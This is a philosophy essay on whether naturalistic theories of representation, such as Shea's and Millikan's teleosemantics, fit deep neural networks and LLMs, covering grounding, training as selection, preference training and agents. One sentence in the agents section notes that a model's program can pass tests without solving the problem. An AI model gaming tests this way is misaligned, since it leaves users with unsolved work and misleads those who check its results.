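# Do deep neural networks need their own theory of representation?

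## The question and the ideas it rests on

In cognitive science, a representation is an internal state that stands for something and guides behaviour by doing so. Psychologists and neuroscientists use such states to explain much of what people and other animals do, and researchers who study artificial neural networks have adopted both the word and many of the methods. For example, given the words "The keys to the cabinet", a language model normally assigns a higher probability to "are" than to "is" as the next word, even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. A researcher finds a pattern of activity inside the model that occurs with plural subjects but not with singular ones, and concludes that the pattern represents the plural. What would make that conclusion true?

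The pattern itself is only a list of numbers, which the computer multiplies and adds. The researcher's interpretation may give it a meaning, as readers give meaning to marks on paper, but that cannot explain the output, because the model favoured "are" before anybody looked. Philosophers face the same difficulty in the study of minds. Words plausibly get their meaning from the thoughts of the people who use them, but thoughts cannot get theirs in the same way without a regress. Philosophers have therefore looked for naturalistic theories of representation, which explain how one thing stands for another in terms of causes, correlations, histories and other facts that do not already involve meaning. They developed these theories for humans and other animals, and it is an open question whether the theories hold for artificial networks as they are, hold after some adjustment, or need to be replaced.

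### Networks, vehicles and contents

A deep neural network (DNN) consists of simple units arranged in many layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by the strength, or weight, of the connection it came through, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result on. A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. It measures how badly the network did on an example, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over millions or billions of examples.

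A large language model (LLM) is a DNN that developers first train to predict text. Millière and Buckner (2026) describe the usual design in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. The model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It revises each list layer by layer, using the other tokens, and then uses the result to compute a probability for every possible next token. Developers then usually train the model further, either on sample conversations and human rankings of its answers or on success at tasks. In the cabinet sentence, information about "keys" has to get past the singular noun "cabinet" to reach the verb's position. Experimenters put "cabinet" there because a model that merely matched the verb to the nearest noun would favour "is".

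The word "representation" tends to blur the difference between a vehicle, the physical or computational state that does the representing, and its content, which is what that state represents. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, illustrates the difference with the string of letters "barn", whose content is a farm building in English and a child in Swedish. In a brain, the vehicle may be a pattern of firing across many neurons. In the LLM, it would be a pattern of activation in some layer, and its content would be that the subject is plural.

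Anyone who knew all the weights could trace every step from "The keys to the cabinet" to "are" in terms of vehicles alone, without mentioning plurals. A theory of representation therefore has to explain both why a state has one content rather than another and what ascribing content adds to an explanation. In *Robustness, exploitable relations and history*, Sánchez calls these the content determination challenge and the job description challenge.

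Machine-learning researchers often use "representation" in a weaker sense. Millière and Buckner observe that researchers apply it loosely to any activation pattern that correlates with a feature of the input or mediates between layers. In this sense the pattern for plural subjects trivially counts as a representation, as does nearly everything else inside a network. But this sense leaves out error. Suppose a model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are". Perhaps an internal state wrongly marked the subject as plural, and the later layers responded correctly to that marking. Or perhaps the state was right and a later step failed. The distinction between these faults makes sense only if an internal state can be wrong about something. This kind of error is called a misrepresentation, and theories of representation succeed or fail largely by how they handle such errors.

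### Information, and the frog that snaps at bees

Most theories begin with an information condition: a state must depend statistically on what it represents. Information theory supplies a measure of the dependence. Claude Shannon, whose 1948 paper founded the field, measured the uncertainty of a source by what he called entropy, which Isaac (2018) describes as a weighted average of the log probabilities of its symbols. Written H(X), the entropy of a feature X is the sum of −p log₂ p over the feature's possible values, where p is the probability of each. The mutual information between the feature and an internal state Y is the amount by which knowledge of the state lowers that uncertainty:

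I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Suppose X is whether a sentence's subject is plural, and half the sentences in a sample have plural subjects. Then H(X) is 1 bit. Suppose also that the internal state, Y, matches the right answer 90% of the time for both singular and plural subjects. Knowing Y leaves an uncertainty of H(X|Y) = −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1), or about 0.47 bits, so the state carries about 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about whether the subject is plural. It would carry 1 bit if it always matched and none if it matched only half the time.

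The same calculation shows that carrying information is different from having content. A state that matched the right answer only 10% of the time would also carry 0.53 bits, since an observer could reverse it. The measure captures how much the state and the answer depend on each other, not whether the state is right. It is also symmetrical, so the subject's grammatical number carries exactly as much information about the state as the state carries about the number, yet nobody thinks that plural nouns represent activation patterns.

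The standard example of what goes wrong is a frog. Certain cells in its visual system fire when a fly passes, and the frog snaps, but occasionally a bee sets off the same cells. We would like to say that the frog's internal state then wrongly represents a fly. But if a state simply represents whatever reliably causes it, then, as Millière and Buckner explain, the content has to be "fly or bee", and the state was correct. Any other cause of firing, such as a drifting seed, would also become part of the content.

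Finding the strongest correlation does not identify what a neural state represents. Suppose 90% of a neuron's firings follow a fly and 10% follow a bee. Given a firing, the probability of a fly is 0.9, but the probability of a fly or a bee is 1, so "fly or bee" has the stronger correlation. Shea adds that a neural state usually correlates most strongly with other neural states close to it, and that an animal may depend on a weak correlation when the stakes are high. For example, it can be worth responding to a state that only slightly raises the probability of a predator.

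### Use, function and structure

The second ingredient is a use condition, which requires the system's later processing to rely on the information. Without it, a state could count as representing that a subject is plural even if it had no effect on the verb. What a state represents should also have something to do with what the system does in response. But use alone, like correlation alone, can't explain how the frog could make a mistake. The frog snaps at bees as well as flies, so if its snapping fixes the content, the content is roughly "something to snap at", and snapping at a bee is not an error.

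Both conditions lack a standard, and most naturalistic theories find one in function, meaning what a state is supposed to do. A heart is supposed to pump blood, and a heart that has stopped still has that function, because hearts were selected for pumping. Similarly, frogs have their snapping mechanism because it fed their ancestors. Snapping at bees didn't help feed them, so a state that fires at a bee has failed to perform its function, even if it fires at bees quite often. Theories of this kind are called teleosemantic. The entry *Mental Representation* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives Ruth Millikan's 1984 book as their first full formulation.

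Millikan's best-known case is the dance by which a honeybee directs other bees to nectar. Two seconds of vertical waggling, say, sends them 400 metres towards the sun. The dance means that there is nectar at that spot because the colony's ancestors benefited from following dances of that form by finding nectar at the place indicated. If the bees arrive to find that the field has been mown and there is no nectar, the dance was false.

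Evolution cannot supply every function directly, because an animal learns most of what its brain represents. On Millikan's account, some learned states inherit a function from the mechanism that produced them. A mechanism that evolved to recognise faces, for example, can produce a state whose function is to track one particular father. This works for specialised mechanisms, but the purpose of a general capacity to find patterns in sensory input is too broad to determine what each new state is about. Fred Dretske therefore proposed that learning can itself create functions. Suppose an animal discovers that reaching to the right when a light comes on gets it a peanut, and the reward fixes the habit. The habit took hold because the light correlates with the peanut, so on Dretske's account the new internal state represents that there is a peanut on the right. Whether learning can create functions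 without help from evolution is important for networks, which have a training history but no biological ancestors.

Another idea is structural correspondence, a match between relations among vehicles and relations among the things they represent. A map represents a town because distances between marks on the paper match distances between places on the ground. The rat's hippocampus contains place cells, each active when the animal is in a particular location. Cells for neighbouring locations tend to be active together, and the rat uses this pattern to work out routes. Joint activity between cells therefore stands for nearness between places.

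Correspondences are even easier to find than correlations, since almost any collection of states matches something if one is free to choose the relations. The usual remedy is to require that the system use the correspondence. Artiga (2026) roughly defines a structural representation as a mechanism that accomplishes some task by means of a structural correspondence between a set of vehicles and a target domain, but doubts whether the concept, on any reading, can serve the theoretical purposes that recent authors expect it to. The concept would be of little use for the plural in any case, because a state with two values, singular and plural, has hardly any structure to match. It is more useful where a network has many related states, perhaps for cities or colours.

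### How Shea combines the ingredients

Nicholas Shea's theory is a good example of how the parts fit together, partly because he developed it using detailed cases from psychology and neuroscience. He sets aside consciousness, belief and desire, and the giving of reasons, and asks only about the simpler states that explanations in cognitive science rely on. We can therefore ask his question about an LLM without first deciding whether LLMs have beliefs or experiences.

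The theory starts from the outcomes a system achieves. Shea calls an outcome a task function if the system produces it robustly, from a range of inputs and in a range of external conditions, and if it has a suitable history. Natural selection may have favoured the outcome, the system may have learned it from feedback, or it may have helped the individual organism to survive. A designer's intention can take the place of this history. Internal states then have content if they stand in a relation of correlation or structural correspondence to the world, and if the system performs its task by processing them in a way that exploits that relation.

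Shea illustrates this with an imaginary machine that moves along a line and stops at a certain point. It has an internal register, r, that varies with its distance from the start. The machine subtracts r from a fixed value, t, and the result, δ = t − r, drives the wheels. Suppose t is 10 and r equals the distance in metres. At the 4-metre mark, δ is 6 and the machine rolls forward, ever more slowly, until it stops at 10. If somebody pushes it on to 13, δ becomes −3 and it rolls back. The outcome is robust because the machine reaches the same place from many starting points and despite interference.

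Now suppose that a fault adds 2 to the register, so the machine stops at 8, where r reads 10. It is natural to say that the machine fails because r misrepresents its position, but one could equally say that it now aims for the 8-metre mark and succeeds every time. Shea thinks there would be no reason to prefer either description if the parts had come together by accident a moment ago. So he adds a history in which t kept changing at random until the machine happened to reach a power source at 10 metres and recharge, at which point t stayed fixed. From then on the machine goes to 10 because going there got it recharged. Stopping at 8 is a failure by the standard of that history, and the error in r explains it.

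Shea answers the job description challenge by saying that correct representation explains success and misrepresentation explains failure. He contrasts the machine with a rifle. Pulling a rifle's trigger moves the firing pin, which fires the bullet, so a theorist could say the pin represents that somebody has pulled the trigger. But this adds nothing to the explanation, because each step in the representational account matches a step in the mechanical one. The machine on its line is slightly different, because many different inputs and wheel movements lead to one distant result. An account that listed each of them separately would miss what they have in common.

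On paper, the account applies fairly well to the LLM. The outcome is a verb that agrees with its subject, across very many sentences and despite intervening nouns. The pattern in the middle layers correlates with the number of the subject, and later layers rely on that pattern. Training preserved the weights that produce it because agreement lowers the prediction error. If all this holds, and if training is the right kind of history, the researcher's conclusion is true, and the model misrepresents a singular subject when that subject produces the plural pattern. Experiments can test the correlation and the reliance, as later sections describe. Whether training is the right kind of history is a question for the theory, because no measurement of an activation pattern could show that it is.

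Function rules out bees as what the frog's cells represent, but it leaves several ways to describe the fly. The cells fire at flies, at frog food and at small dark moving things, and in an ordinary pond these are mostly the same objects. Shea picks the correlation that most directly explains the system's success. Detecting small dark things feeds a frog only because those around ponds tend to be edible, so that explanation needs an extra step. The correlation with nutritious flying objects explains the success without that step, so on Shea's account the cells represent nutritious flying objects.

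Egan (2020) objects in *Content is pragmatic* that theorists have this preference, not frogs. She argues that all three correlations are real, that the frog exploits them equally, and that an explanation with fewer steps is merely more convenient. She concludes that content is a useful gloss on a mechanism that scientists could describe fully without it. Shea argues in defence that explanatory relations of this kind are objective dependencies, which other sciences also take for granted. That seems to answer a different objection, since Egan accepts that the correlations are objective and asks what singles one of them out.

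The pattern for the plural also has rival descriptions. It might represent that the subject is plural, that a plural verb should follow, or that there is more than one key. If Egan is right, the choice among these depends partly on what the researcher wants to explain. But her argument applies equally to frogs and networks, so it is not a reason to have one theory for organisms and another for DNNs.

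### Three options

The 33rd annual meeting of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, ESPP (2026), took place in Utrecht from 30 June to 3 July. One of the talks addressed the choice between theories directly, under the title *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*. The abstract carries no name, but the conference programme lists Dimitri Coelho Mollo as the speaker. He distinguishes three options for a theory of internal representation in current AI systems:

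- The best existing theories apply to these systems in full.
- The best existing theories apply, but only after important adjustments.
- AI systems need a theory substantially different from the theories for biological systems.

Coelho Mollo is explicitly neutral on whether AI systems are cognitive, so none of the options presupposes that a DNN has a mind. He thinks the first option is unlikely to succeed. He finds the second plausible, but thinks it is unclear how large the adjustments would be and whether they are tenable. He recommends that philosophers try the third, a separate theory, but warns that it may turn into the second or undermine the use of cognitive methods on AI.

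Shea defends the first option, writing in a short summary of his position that accounts like his are "equally applicable" to deep neural networks. He and Coelho Mollo disagree partly because they start from different theories. Coelho Mollo describes the common core of existing theories as physical states that stand in causal and informational relations to the world and that natural selection has given the function of carrying information about it. Networks don't fit that core, so counting training as a source of functions already adjusts the theory. Shea's theory already includes learning from feedback, so for him no adjustment is needed. The line between the first two options thus depends on which existing theory one has in mind. Under either theory, it remains a question whether training really is learning of the required kind, and whether a system whose only contact with the world is through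 human texts and pictures can have states that are about the world.

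## Why theories made for organisms may not fit networks, and how they could be adjusted

In the ESPP talk, Coelho Mollo gave two reasons against applying existing theories to DNNs unchanged: networks lack direct contact with the world, and they may lack the right history of selection. Stating each reason as an argument shows what a defender of representation in networks has to deny.

### The argument from missing contact

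1. An internal state represents something in the world only if it stands in a direct causal and informational relation to things of that kind.
2. Most DNNs learn from representations that people made, such as texts and photographs, so their states stand in direct relations only to those.
3. Therefore their states represent texts and photographs, or at most the ways in which people describe and depict the world.

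A thought experiment by the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller seems to support the conclusion. Two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the people. Its replies about coconuts may be sensible, but it has never come across a coconut, and nothing seems to connect its internal states with coconuts rather than with the signal for them. An LLM that has processed only text appears to be in the same position.

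The most detailed reply is Coelho Mollo and Millière's *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), which they have since revised in response to critics. The title adapts an older puzzle about symbols, in which someone who tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary only gets from one unknown symbol to another. Similarly, an LLM computes with vectors (lists of numbers) and seems to get only from one vector to another.

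They first distinguish several senses of "grounding". Researchers call a word grounded when a system links it to images or movements, to other words, to entries in a database, or to an understanding that two speakers share. Each of these links leads to another representation, whose content still has to be explained. Only what they call referential grounding, the relation between a representation and the thing it is about, avoids this regress. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, accepts this step, although he thinks the problem remains unsolved. Giving a model pictures therefore does not automatically help, because a link between the vector for "dog" and the vector for a picture of a dog is still a link between vectors.

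Coelho Mollo and Millière then deny the first premise. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet their thoughts about uranium are about uranium, because they learned of it from others who had learned of it from others. Text is connected to the world in a similar way, because the world affects what people write. People write "Paris" near "France" partly because of where Paris is, and they tend to narrate events in the order they happened. On this view, LLMs are connected to the world through testimony, as most people are to uranium.

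How much can such a chain deliver? Take a fact with two equally likely values. Suppose that texts report it correctly 90% of the time, that a state in the model matches the texts 90% of the time, and that the two sorts of error are independent. The state matches the fact when both links are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

It therefore carries about 0.53 bits of information about the texts and 0.32 bits about the fact. If the model gets information about the world only through texts, no state can carry more information about the world than about the texts. If a state always represented whatever it correlated with most strongly, the sceptic would be right. But that rule also fails for brains, because a neural state usually correlates best with other neural states nearby. Something other than the strength of the correlation must therefore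 determine what a state is about. In most existing theories this is function, so the first argument depends on the second.

One remaining objection, raised by Williams (2025) in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, is that words often occur in the absence of what they refer to. We talk about past, possible and fictional coconuts, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that one is nearby. This is a serious problem for any account on which a state represents a coconut here and now. It matters less for standing facts, because texts that mention Poland can carry information about which city is its capital wherever they are written.

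The other objection is to the comparison with uranium, since somebody who knows uranium only from books has at least handled other metals and met other people. In a 2026 blog post with the same title as their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that an LLM's complete dependence on human intermediaries is a substantial difference from the biological case. The first premise could therefore be weakened to the claim that every system with representations needs some direct contact of its own with the world. Organisms always meet this condition, so people developing theories for them have had little reason to ask whether it is essential. An adjusted theory would have to explain why it isn't.

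Saul Kripke's theory of names might explain how an LLM's words refer to things without appealing to its internal states, but it does not help much in explaining the LLM's behaviour by what it represents. On this theory, as Millière and Buckner explain, a name refers to something through a chain of uses going back to an initial naming, and a speaker may know almost nothing about the thing named. The word "uranium" in an LLM's output might then refer to uranium because it did in the training texts. Kripke required speakers to intend to use a name as others do, and philosophers disagree about whether LLMs can meet this requirement or need to. Even if the LLM's word does refer to uranium, that is not enough to explain behaviour, since the same word on a printed page also refers to uranium and nobody explains the page's behaviour by what it represents.

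### Whether training is a kind of selection

The argument from missing selection starts from function:

1. An internal state represents something only if it has the function of carrying information about it.
2. States get such functions from natural selection, or from a kind of learning that selects them for carrying that information.
3. DNNs did not evolve, and their training is not learning of this kind.
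4. Therefore their states represent nothing.

The third premise contains two doubts. Training may not be selection at all, or it may select only for states that carry information about text.

The first doubt depends largely on how closely a process must resemble evolution to create functions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, supporters of these theories usually hold that functions arise through natural selection "or by some other similar process". Many philosophers of biology count only the selection of things that reproduce. They can extend this to trial-and-error learning, where an animal repeats some actions more often than others, but it is harder to include a network, whose single set of weights changes but leaves no offspring. Other philosophers see no good reason for the restriction. Connections in a growing brain compete,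 and some persist because they did something useful while their rivals disappeared. If persistence of this kind can create functions, reproduction is unnecessary, and a network's weights are much better candidates for having them.

Some philosophers doubt that even animals learn this way. They argue that acquiring a concept does not usually look like producing many variants and keeping only the best, and that even if it did, this would not be enough to give the result a function. In *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, Roloff responds to a related objection, that theories based on selection cannot assign functions to traits that first appear during an individual's life. He argues that this objection misreads Millikan, whose theory lets a new product take its function from the mechanism that made it.

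Millikan's idea is useful for networks because training adjusts weights, while the vehicles of representation are activations. Many activations occur only once, in response to a new prompt, so nothing can have selected them individually. A honeybee's dance may also be new, but it has content because evolution selected the system that produces and reads such dances. Similarly, a new activation could have a function if training selected the weights that produce and use it.

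Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that training does select weights, because configurations that reduce the error tend to persist, as traits that raise fitness do. The main difference they see is that mutations are random, whereas gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight in the direction that lowers the error. They think this difference is irrelevant, since both processes give the system a goal and with it a standard of normal and abnormal performance.

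A small calculation supports them on direction. Imagine many copies of a network with small random changes to their weights, each change having variance s². Let the copies leave descendants in proportion to e^(−kL), where L is a copy's error and k is the strength of selection. To a first approximation, the average weights shift in one generation by

−k s² ∇L

where ∇L lists how steeply the error rises with each weight. Gradient descent shifts the weights by −η∇L, where η is the step size. With η = k s², blind variation and directed adjustment move the weights, on average, by the same amount in the same direction.

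This does not yet show that gradient descent creates functions. A ball also rolls down the steepest slope, and its resting place has no function. Hearts differ in that they exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood. A single step of gradient descent lacks this kind of history, since it changes a weight based on how a slight change would affect the error, before the network has tried the new value. Over billions of examples, though, training weakens connections that raise the error, and the ones that last do so partly because of what they contributed to earlier outputs. This is close to Dretske's claim that a habit takes hold because a light goes with a peanut. It also fits Shea's requirement that feedback stabilise an outcome. Philosophers who think functions require copying will not accept that this is enough, but they also have to say how much of what animals learn can have a function.

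Coelho Mollo and Millière accept an odd result of making representation depend on history. Suppose an untrained network received random weights that happened to match those of a trained LLM exactly. It would give the same answers to every question, yet on their account its states would represent nothing, because no process had selected them. They also consider a network that has learned only to predict text but ends up, by luck, with the weights of one that had further training. It would have only the contents that learning to predict text can supply. Two networks that are identical in every measurable respect can therefore differ in what they represent. These theories have the same result for organisms, so it gives no special reason to treat networks differently.

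### What next-word prediction selects for

Even if training does select, it may select only for tracking text. The best-known argument for this second doubt, which Millière and Buckner also cite, comes from the philosopher Patrick Butlin. In 2021 he considered GPT-3, an LLM trained only to predict text. He argued that a system's internal states represent whatever the system needs to keep track of to do its job. GPT-3's job was to continue texts in a likely way, so it had to keep track of which words had occurred, in what order, and which words tend to come next, perhaps along with some grammar. Butlin concluded that it could represent the word "rash" but not rashes.

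Butlin contrasted GPT-3 with an imagined chatbot that sorts medical patients. Like GPT-3, this chatbot receives and produces only text, but its job is to reach correct diagnoses and recommend suitable action, which requires states that carry information about the patient's skin. Butlin's objection is therefore based on GPT-3's task, not on its inability to see.

Butlin thought that the statistics of text explained GPT-3's answers to trivia questions better than factual knowledge did. GPT-3 answered 64.3% of the questions in a trivia test without being given any helpful context, which might suggest that it had such knowledge. But a model can answer "Richard I" when asked who was king of England before John because sentences to that effect are common, without representing anything about kings. We would also expect such a model to repeat common misconceptions. A use gives an artefact the relevant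 kind of function only if it guided how somebody made or modified the artefact. People used GPT-3 to find things out, but nobody had trained it for that purpose, so this use did not give it that kind of function.

The argument is a strong reason not to simply assume that a text predictor represents facts about the world. It is weaker when it infers what the parts represent from what the whole system does. Natural selection favours whatever increases reproduction, but a heart's function is to pump blood, and a frog's cells represent flies, not reproduction. A part can have its own function that contributes to what the whole achieves. Goldstein and Levinstein make this point about LLMs, which might represent the world in order to predict the next word.

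Coelho Mollo and Millière explain why such a means might develop. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations. A model could store the countless sentences that might follow a story in which Anna puts her keys in a drawer, or it could keep track of where the keys are and work out the continuations from that. The second method needs much less capacity, so training should favour states that track the situation the text describes. They support this with Othello-GPT, a small model trained on the moves of a board game, whose internal states carry information about the board and affect its predictions. But they limit the argument to restricted domains and describe it as the more controversial of their two arguments.

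They are right to be cautious. In their Othello example, the sequence of moves completely determines the position on the board, so a faithful transcript cannot be wrong about it. A state that tracks what the transcript implies will also track the board, and we cannot tell from this case which of the two training selected for. In ordinary text, what the text implies often differs from what is true. Anna, for example, is a character in a story, and the keys do not exist. Efficient prediction favours a state that tracks the situation the text describes, whether or not that situation exists.

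### Training on human preferences

The main argument in Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore concerns what developers do after text prediction. They call text prediction an LLM's proximate function and ask whether the model also has ultimate functions, which it performs by predicting text and which depend on the world. Their example is a simplified case of direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of answers:

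1. Developers start with an LLM that can already follow instructions.
2. Judges compare pairs of its answers and choose the one that contains more truth and less falsehood.
3. Training raises the probability of the chosen answers and lowers that of the rejected ones.
4. Internal states that carry information about the relevant facts help to produce the chosen answers, so training strengthens or preserves them for that reason.
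5. These states therefore have the function of carrying that information, and they misrepresent when they get the facts wrong.

The third step has a precise form. Let A be the chosen answer and B the rejected one. Write p for the probability the model now gives an answer and p₀ for the probability it gave before this stage. The quantity that training reduces is

loss = −ln σ( β [ ln(p(A)/p₀(A)) − ln(p(B)/p₀(B)) ] )

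where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and the constant β controls how closely the model has to stay to its earlier behaviour. At the start p equals p₀, the bracket is zero and the loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, the bracket becomes ln 4, σ becomes 0.8 and the loss falls to about 0.22.

The argument doesn't require models to be perfectly accurate. A model that often makes things up can still have states whose function is to track facts. Developers also use standards other than honesty, such as whether an answer was helpful or harmful, and these too depend on what happens outside the text.

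Grindrod objected in 2024 that training on text is what makes LLMs so capable, so it would be odd if a comparatively minor procedure determined whether they have content. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that capability and content are separate, because simple animals have states with content and a complex system might produce impressive outputs without having any such states.

That answers Grindrod, but the fourth step of their argument has another gap. Most of a model's internal states formed while it was learning to predict text, and preference training is designed to keep the model close to its earlier behaviour. A state may therefore survive preference training because it helped to produce true answers, or merely because nothing in that training worked against it. It gains a new function only in the first case. To tell the two cases apart, we would need to know whether training would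 have altered the state if the state had carried less information about the facts.

### What structural correspondence would require

An LLM might also represent the world as a map does, by having relations among its parts that match relations among the things it represents. Researchers have found many such matches in LLMs. In one study that Williams describes, words for similar colours produced similar activations in models that had learned only from text. But matches are easy to find, so Williams sets two conditions that a match must meet to supply content.

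The first requirement is causal sensitivity, which means that later processing must respond to the relations among the internal states. If neurons differed slightly in hue and their hues happened to match something in the environment, the match would not meet this requirement, because nothing in the brain responds to hue. The second requirement is success relevance, which means that the system must do better at its task the more closely the internal relations match the external ones.

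The second condition depends on which task we assign to the model. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków, hardly anybody had heard, and nobody retrained the model. The answer "Warsaw" would be a failure if the task was to name the capital, but a success if the task was to predict what people write. Like Coelho Mollo and Millière, Williams uses the model's training to decide which task it has. Training on text prediction rewards probable words even when they are false, while preference training can penalise an answer for being false. But Williams also allows that a model trained only to predict text might use a match with the real world as an intermediate step.

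Williams proposes an experiment that would alter a model's activations so that their relations match either the real pairs of countries and capitals or the pairs that occur together most often in text, and then compare which change improves performance more. These pairs can differ because texts often mention Australia with Sydney and Nigeria with Lagos, although neither city is the capital. For a text predictor, performance would mean the probability it gives to the words that actually follow; for a model trained on preferences, it would mean true answers. The closest existing study that Williams discusses altered only the match with real geography, so it could not compare the two.

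A clear result could show that a model uses more than crude co-occurrence, but it would still not settle whether the model represents the world or only human accounts of it, because people also write that Canberra is the capital of Australia. To tell these apart, the experiment would need cases in which the human accounts are wrong.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that LLMs meet conditions from several theories at once. Their internal states carry information about the world, affect outputs, support familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from selection. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks LLMs fail every serious theory, but a weaker case for any particular content, because the evidence comes from different systems: a board-game model for causal effects, GPT-3 for the structure of colours and directions, and training in general for selection.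 A theory that combines these conditions requires a single state to meet all of them with respect to the same thing. The claim that weights have the function of reducing error also leaves open whether they do so by tracking the world or text.

### Classifiers, robots and agents

Neither argument applies equally to all DNNs. The argument from missing contact is weak for a network that sorts photographs of animals. A dog's shape affects a photograph through light, whatever the photographer believes, so the causal chain from dog to network is short and does not pass through anyone's description. The doubt about selection remains, because training compares the network's answer with a label that a person chose. If the labellers regularly mistook coyotes for dogs, training would favour states that respond to both.

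CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions, is a harder case. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that its states represent the world, because its training rewards only correct matching.

Connecting an LLM to a robot does not necessarily change what the LLM's states represent. In SayCan, an LLM breaks a spoken request into steps that a separate controller carries out, but nobody trains the LLM further on whether the robot succeeds, so the body adds nothing. Later models such as RT-2 and OpenVLA learn to turn images and instructions directly into movements, and Coelho Mollo and Millière think this training plausibly gives their states new functions tied to physical success. But when a robot learns by imitating recorded demonstrations, the error measures how far its movement departs from the demonstrator's, not whether it completed the task. The case for such functions is much stronger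 when training scores the outcome itself.

The LLM agents of 2025 and 2026 are the strongest challenge to both arguments. An agent is a system in which an LLM takes actions, such as running commands and editing files, and receives the results. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several programs for one problem, a computer runs each against tests, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. This resembles variation and selection more closely than text prediction does. It also gives the model direct contact with its environment, since an error message about a missing file depends on whether the file is there, not on what anyone has written about it.

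A state that tracks whether a file exists could thus be retained because it helps programs run. But people wrote the tests, and a program can pass some of them without solving the problem they were meant to check. Success with files also doesn't give a function to states about uranium. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether an agent's content belongs to the LLM, a planning component, or the whole system of model, memory and tools, and suggest that different parts may acquire content through different histories.

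### World or human account

In the ESPP talk, Coelho Mollo set out two requirements for an adjusted theory. It has to allow indirect links to the world and selection other than natural selection, and it has to show that training selected for states of the world rather than human representations of them. The replies above meet much of the first requirement. The second is harder to meet, as preference training shows.

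Facts about the world enter the loss only through the judges' choice of answer A. If all the judges shared a false belief, training would reward the false answer and produce exactly the same weights as if the belief were true. A fly, by contrast, affects a frog first through the frog's eyes and again through its stomach. The second effect does not depend on how the fly looked, so frogs that snapped at convincing pellets went hungry. Running the program provides a similar check for an agent that writes code. A model trained on judges' opinions has no such check unless the judges compare the answers with something other than what they and others already believe.

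Shea prefers the correlation that explains success most directly, which makes the problem worse. An answer's agreement with the judges directly explains why training rewarded it, whereas its truth explains the reward only if we add that judges mostly believe what is true. By Shea's rule, a state shaped by preference training would represent what people think the capital of Poland is, rather than what it actually is.

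A defender can reply that people's beliefs about capitals are sensitive to the facts. If Kraków had been the capital, writers and judges would have said so, and training would have produced a different model. The facts therefore help explain the model's weights, but so do people's accounts of them, and an adjusted theory needs a reason to prefer the facts, which are the more distant cause. There may be such a reason where judges look things up, run tests or observe results, and there may be none where they rely on common opinion. Coelho Mollo concludes that without such a reason, a network's states would represent how certain groups of people represent the world, and explanations that cite those states would differ fundamentally from the ones cognitive science gives of animals.

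## What earlier theories of connectionist networks tried

Philosophers argued about representation in artificial networks long before LLMs. From the 1980s, researchers known as connectionists tried to explain the mind as the joint activity of many simple units. They built small networks that sorted colours, recognised a few faces or turned written words into speech sounds. A typical network had three layers, with at most a few hundred units between input and output, so a researcher could record how each of those units responded to every input. Even so, it was unclear what the networks represented and which of their states represented it.

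### Content without symbols

Connectionists reacted against the view that the mind works like a conventional computer program. Such a program might store a symbol for dogs in one memory location and apply rules to it, and the programmer decides what the symbol stands for. Bowers (2017), in *Parallel Distributed Processing Theory in the Age of Deep Networks*, identifies two claims that connectionists made against this view. The first is that knowledge is distributed, so that many units together represent a thing and each unit helps to represent many things. The second is that thinking does not work by manipulating symbols.

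In *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky described what might replace symbols. He called the activity of a single unit a subsymbol. Where a traditional model has one symbol for a cup, a network might have activity in dozens of units, each corresponding to some detail finer than the concepts people consciously apply to cups. The network multiplies and adds these activities instead of moving whole symbols around. Smolensky thought traditional models could still roughly describe what large groups of units do together.

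This account leaves the content of each unit to be discovered, because nobody specifies what the hidden units (those between input and output) should respond to. The natural method is to look for what the inputs that activate a unit have in common. In his doctoral thesis, *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (2003), Shea lists problems with this approach. The inputs that activate one unit often share nothing simple, so the theorist has to give the unit a long list of alternatives as its content. If a pattern's content is a mixture of its units' contents, adding a unit or reinterpreting one changes the content of every pattern in the layer. Two networks that perform the same task also rarely have the same contents.

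### Position in a space of activations

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed treating a whole layer's activity as a point in a space, with each unit's activity giving the position along one axis. A layer of three units therefore has a three-dimensional space. In his early work, each axis stood for some property, and a point's content depended on its position along these axes. In one of his examples, a colour space, each axis coded a range of wavelengths.

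Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that this theory could not explain how two systems share a content. Positions in two spaces are comparable only if the spaces have the same dimensions, meaning dimensions that stand for the same properties. But the theory was supposed to explain when two things stand for the same property. Fodor and Lepore called this "the old semantic identity problem back again". On this theory, a network with three hidden units and one with ten could never share a content. Neither could two people, because their brains differ in their neurons and connections, even though people do seem to share thoughts.

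Churchland's revised proposal, from 1998, no longer relied on the axes. Instead, what a point represents depends on where it lies relative to the other points in the same space. He gave a special role to prototypes, the average positions of all the points for one category. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, describes Churchland's main example, a network that Garrison Cottrell and a colleague trained on 64 photographs of eleven people and 13 photographs without faces. It identified 98% of new photographs of the same people. Its hidden layer had separate regions for faces and non-faces, and the face region had separate areas for men and women. According to Churchland, a point halfway between the male and female prototypes represented a face of ambiguous gender.

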